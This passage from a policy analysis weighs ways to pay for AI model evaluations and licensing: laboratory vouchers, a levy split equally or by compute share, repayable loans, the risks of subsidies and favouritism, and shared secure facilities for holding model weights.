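In 2023, NuScale's design became the first small modular reactor design certified in the United States. Later that year, the company and its customers cancelled the first planned plant because its expected costs had risen sharply. The subsidy helped a new company get through licensing but did not make its product competitive.

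The department also gives smaller nuclear companies vouchers, typically worth up to $500,000, for expert time or the use of equipment at a national laboratory. The money goes to the laboratory, not the company. The company contributes at least 20% of the cost, which it can do in staff time or materials.

This design would suit AI evaluation. A $500,000 voucher would pay for one audit at the cheapest level, and the developer could not spend it on chips or salaries. However, the voucher would not pay for ten permanent security staff.

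### Splitting a $200 million bill

A levy on developers could pay for a shared evaluation service without using taxes. A budget of $200 million a year would be 20 times that of the American centre and about two and a half times that of the British one. Ten firms splitting the cost equally would each pay $20 million, but if they paid in proportion to their compute, a firm with 1% of the total would pay $2 million.

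The next table uses invented shares for ten firms. Both methods raise the full $200 million.

| Firms | Share of compute, each | Equal split, each | Split by compute, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | $20 million | $56 million |
| 2 | 5% | $20 million | $10 million |
| 1 | 2% | $20 million | $4 million |
| 4 | 1% | $20 million | $2 million |

The equal split adds a fixed cost larger than the full cost of the middle licence. For a developer whose only other entry cost is a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, it would lower N + 1 by 27%, while a $2 million payment would lower it by 4%. Requiring smaller developers to pay an equal share of a shared service could therefore harm competition more than the costs the service replaced.

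If firms paid by compute, a small developer's share could be well below 1%. MiniMax's research compute bill was $141 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute, so MiniMax would pay at most about $310,000.

The government would need to decide what compute to count. Counting only training runs would encourage developers to shift work into uncounted uses, while counting everything would mean charging companies for serving harmless requests. A licensing agency would have to measure some of this compute anyway to enforce its threshold.

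The largest firms would complain that they were subsidizing their competitors, since three of them provide $168 million of the $200 million in the table. They might accept this if the service also reduced their own testing bills, but they could also expect influence over its staff or priority in the queue. The law would have to prevent their payments from giving them either. It would also need to require a reserve fund, because if one of the three shut down, every other firm's bill would rise by 39%.

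### Objections to subsidies

Taxpayers may ask why they should pay to make a private company's product safe. Carmakers and drug companies pay for their own testing, so the price of the product reflects the danger it creates. Covering the middle licence in full for ten mid-sized developers would cost about $126 million a year. The public might gain lower prices and more choice, but it would get little in return if these developers built nothing customers wanted.

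A loan would shift more of the cost to the company. Suppose the state lent a developer $10 million and collected 5% of its revenue until it had repaid the money. A developer with $50 million in annual revenue would repay it in four years. A developer that failed would owe nothing, so taxpayers would still bear part of the risk, but they would not pay for successful companies.

Subsidies can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If every test were free, a developer could submit an unfinished model, let the evaluators find its faults and then return for another test, which would lengthen the queue for everyone. The state could discourage this by paying for the first test of each model and charging for repeats. A fixed grant is also better than refunding all compliance spending, because evaluators and security firms could raise their prices if they knew the state would pay whatever they charged.

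Officials who hand out money can favour particular companies. A clear rule, such as a voucher for every developer below a certain income that plans to cross the threshold, gives them less discretion than a competition judged on merit. The rule would have to count affiliates' income, as the Illinois law counts their revenue.

A government that invests in AI companies has another reason for favouritism. The British package that gave the AI Security Institute £120 million also added £60 million to a fund that buys shares in British AI companies. If the UK introduced licences, one part of the government could be judging a model's safety while another owned shares in its developer. Foreign applicants would have reason to doubt that they were being treated equally.

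Even generous grants could not quickly supply enough security staff. If ten small developers each received money to hire the ten specialists that the middle licence assumes, they would need 100 in total and would compete for them with one another and with frontier companies. Part of the subsidy would go to higher salaries.

A shared secure facility would need fewer security staff than separate facilities for each developer. It would be most useful to open-weight developers, which need protection only until they publish the weights. If a facility with 30 security staff cost $13.8 million a year and held 20 models a year for three months each, the cost would be $690,000 per model, compared with $1.15 million for a developer to employ ten security staff for three months. A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model would need protection all year, so it would pay about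 four times as much for the same space.
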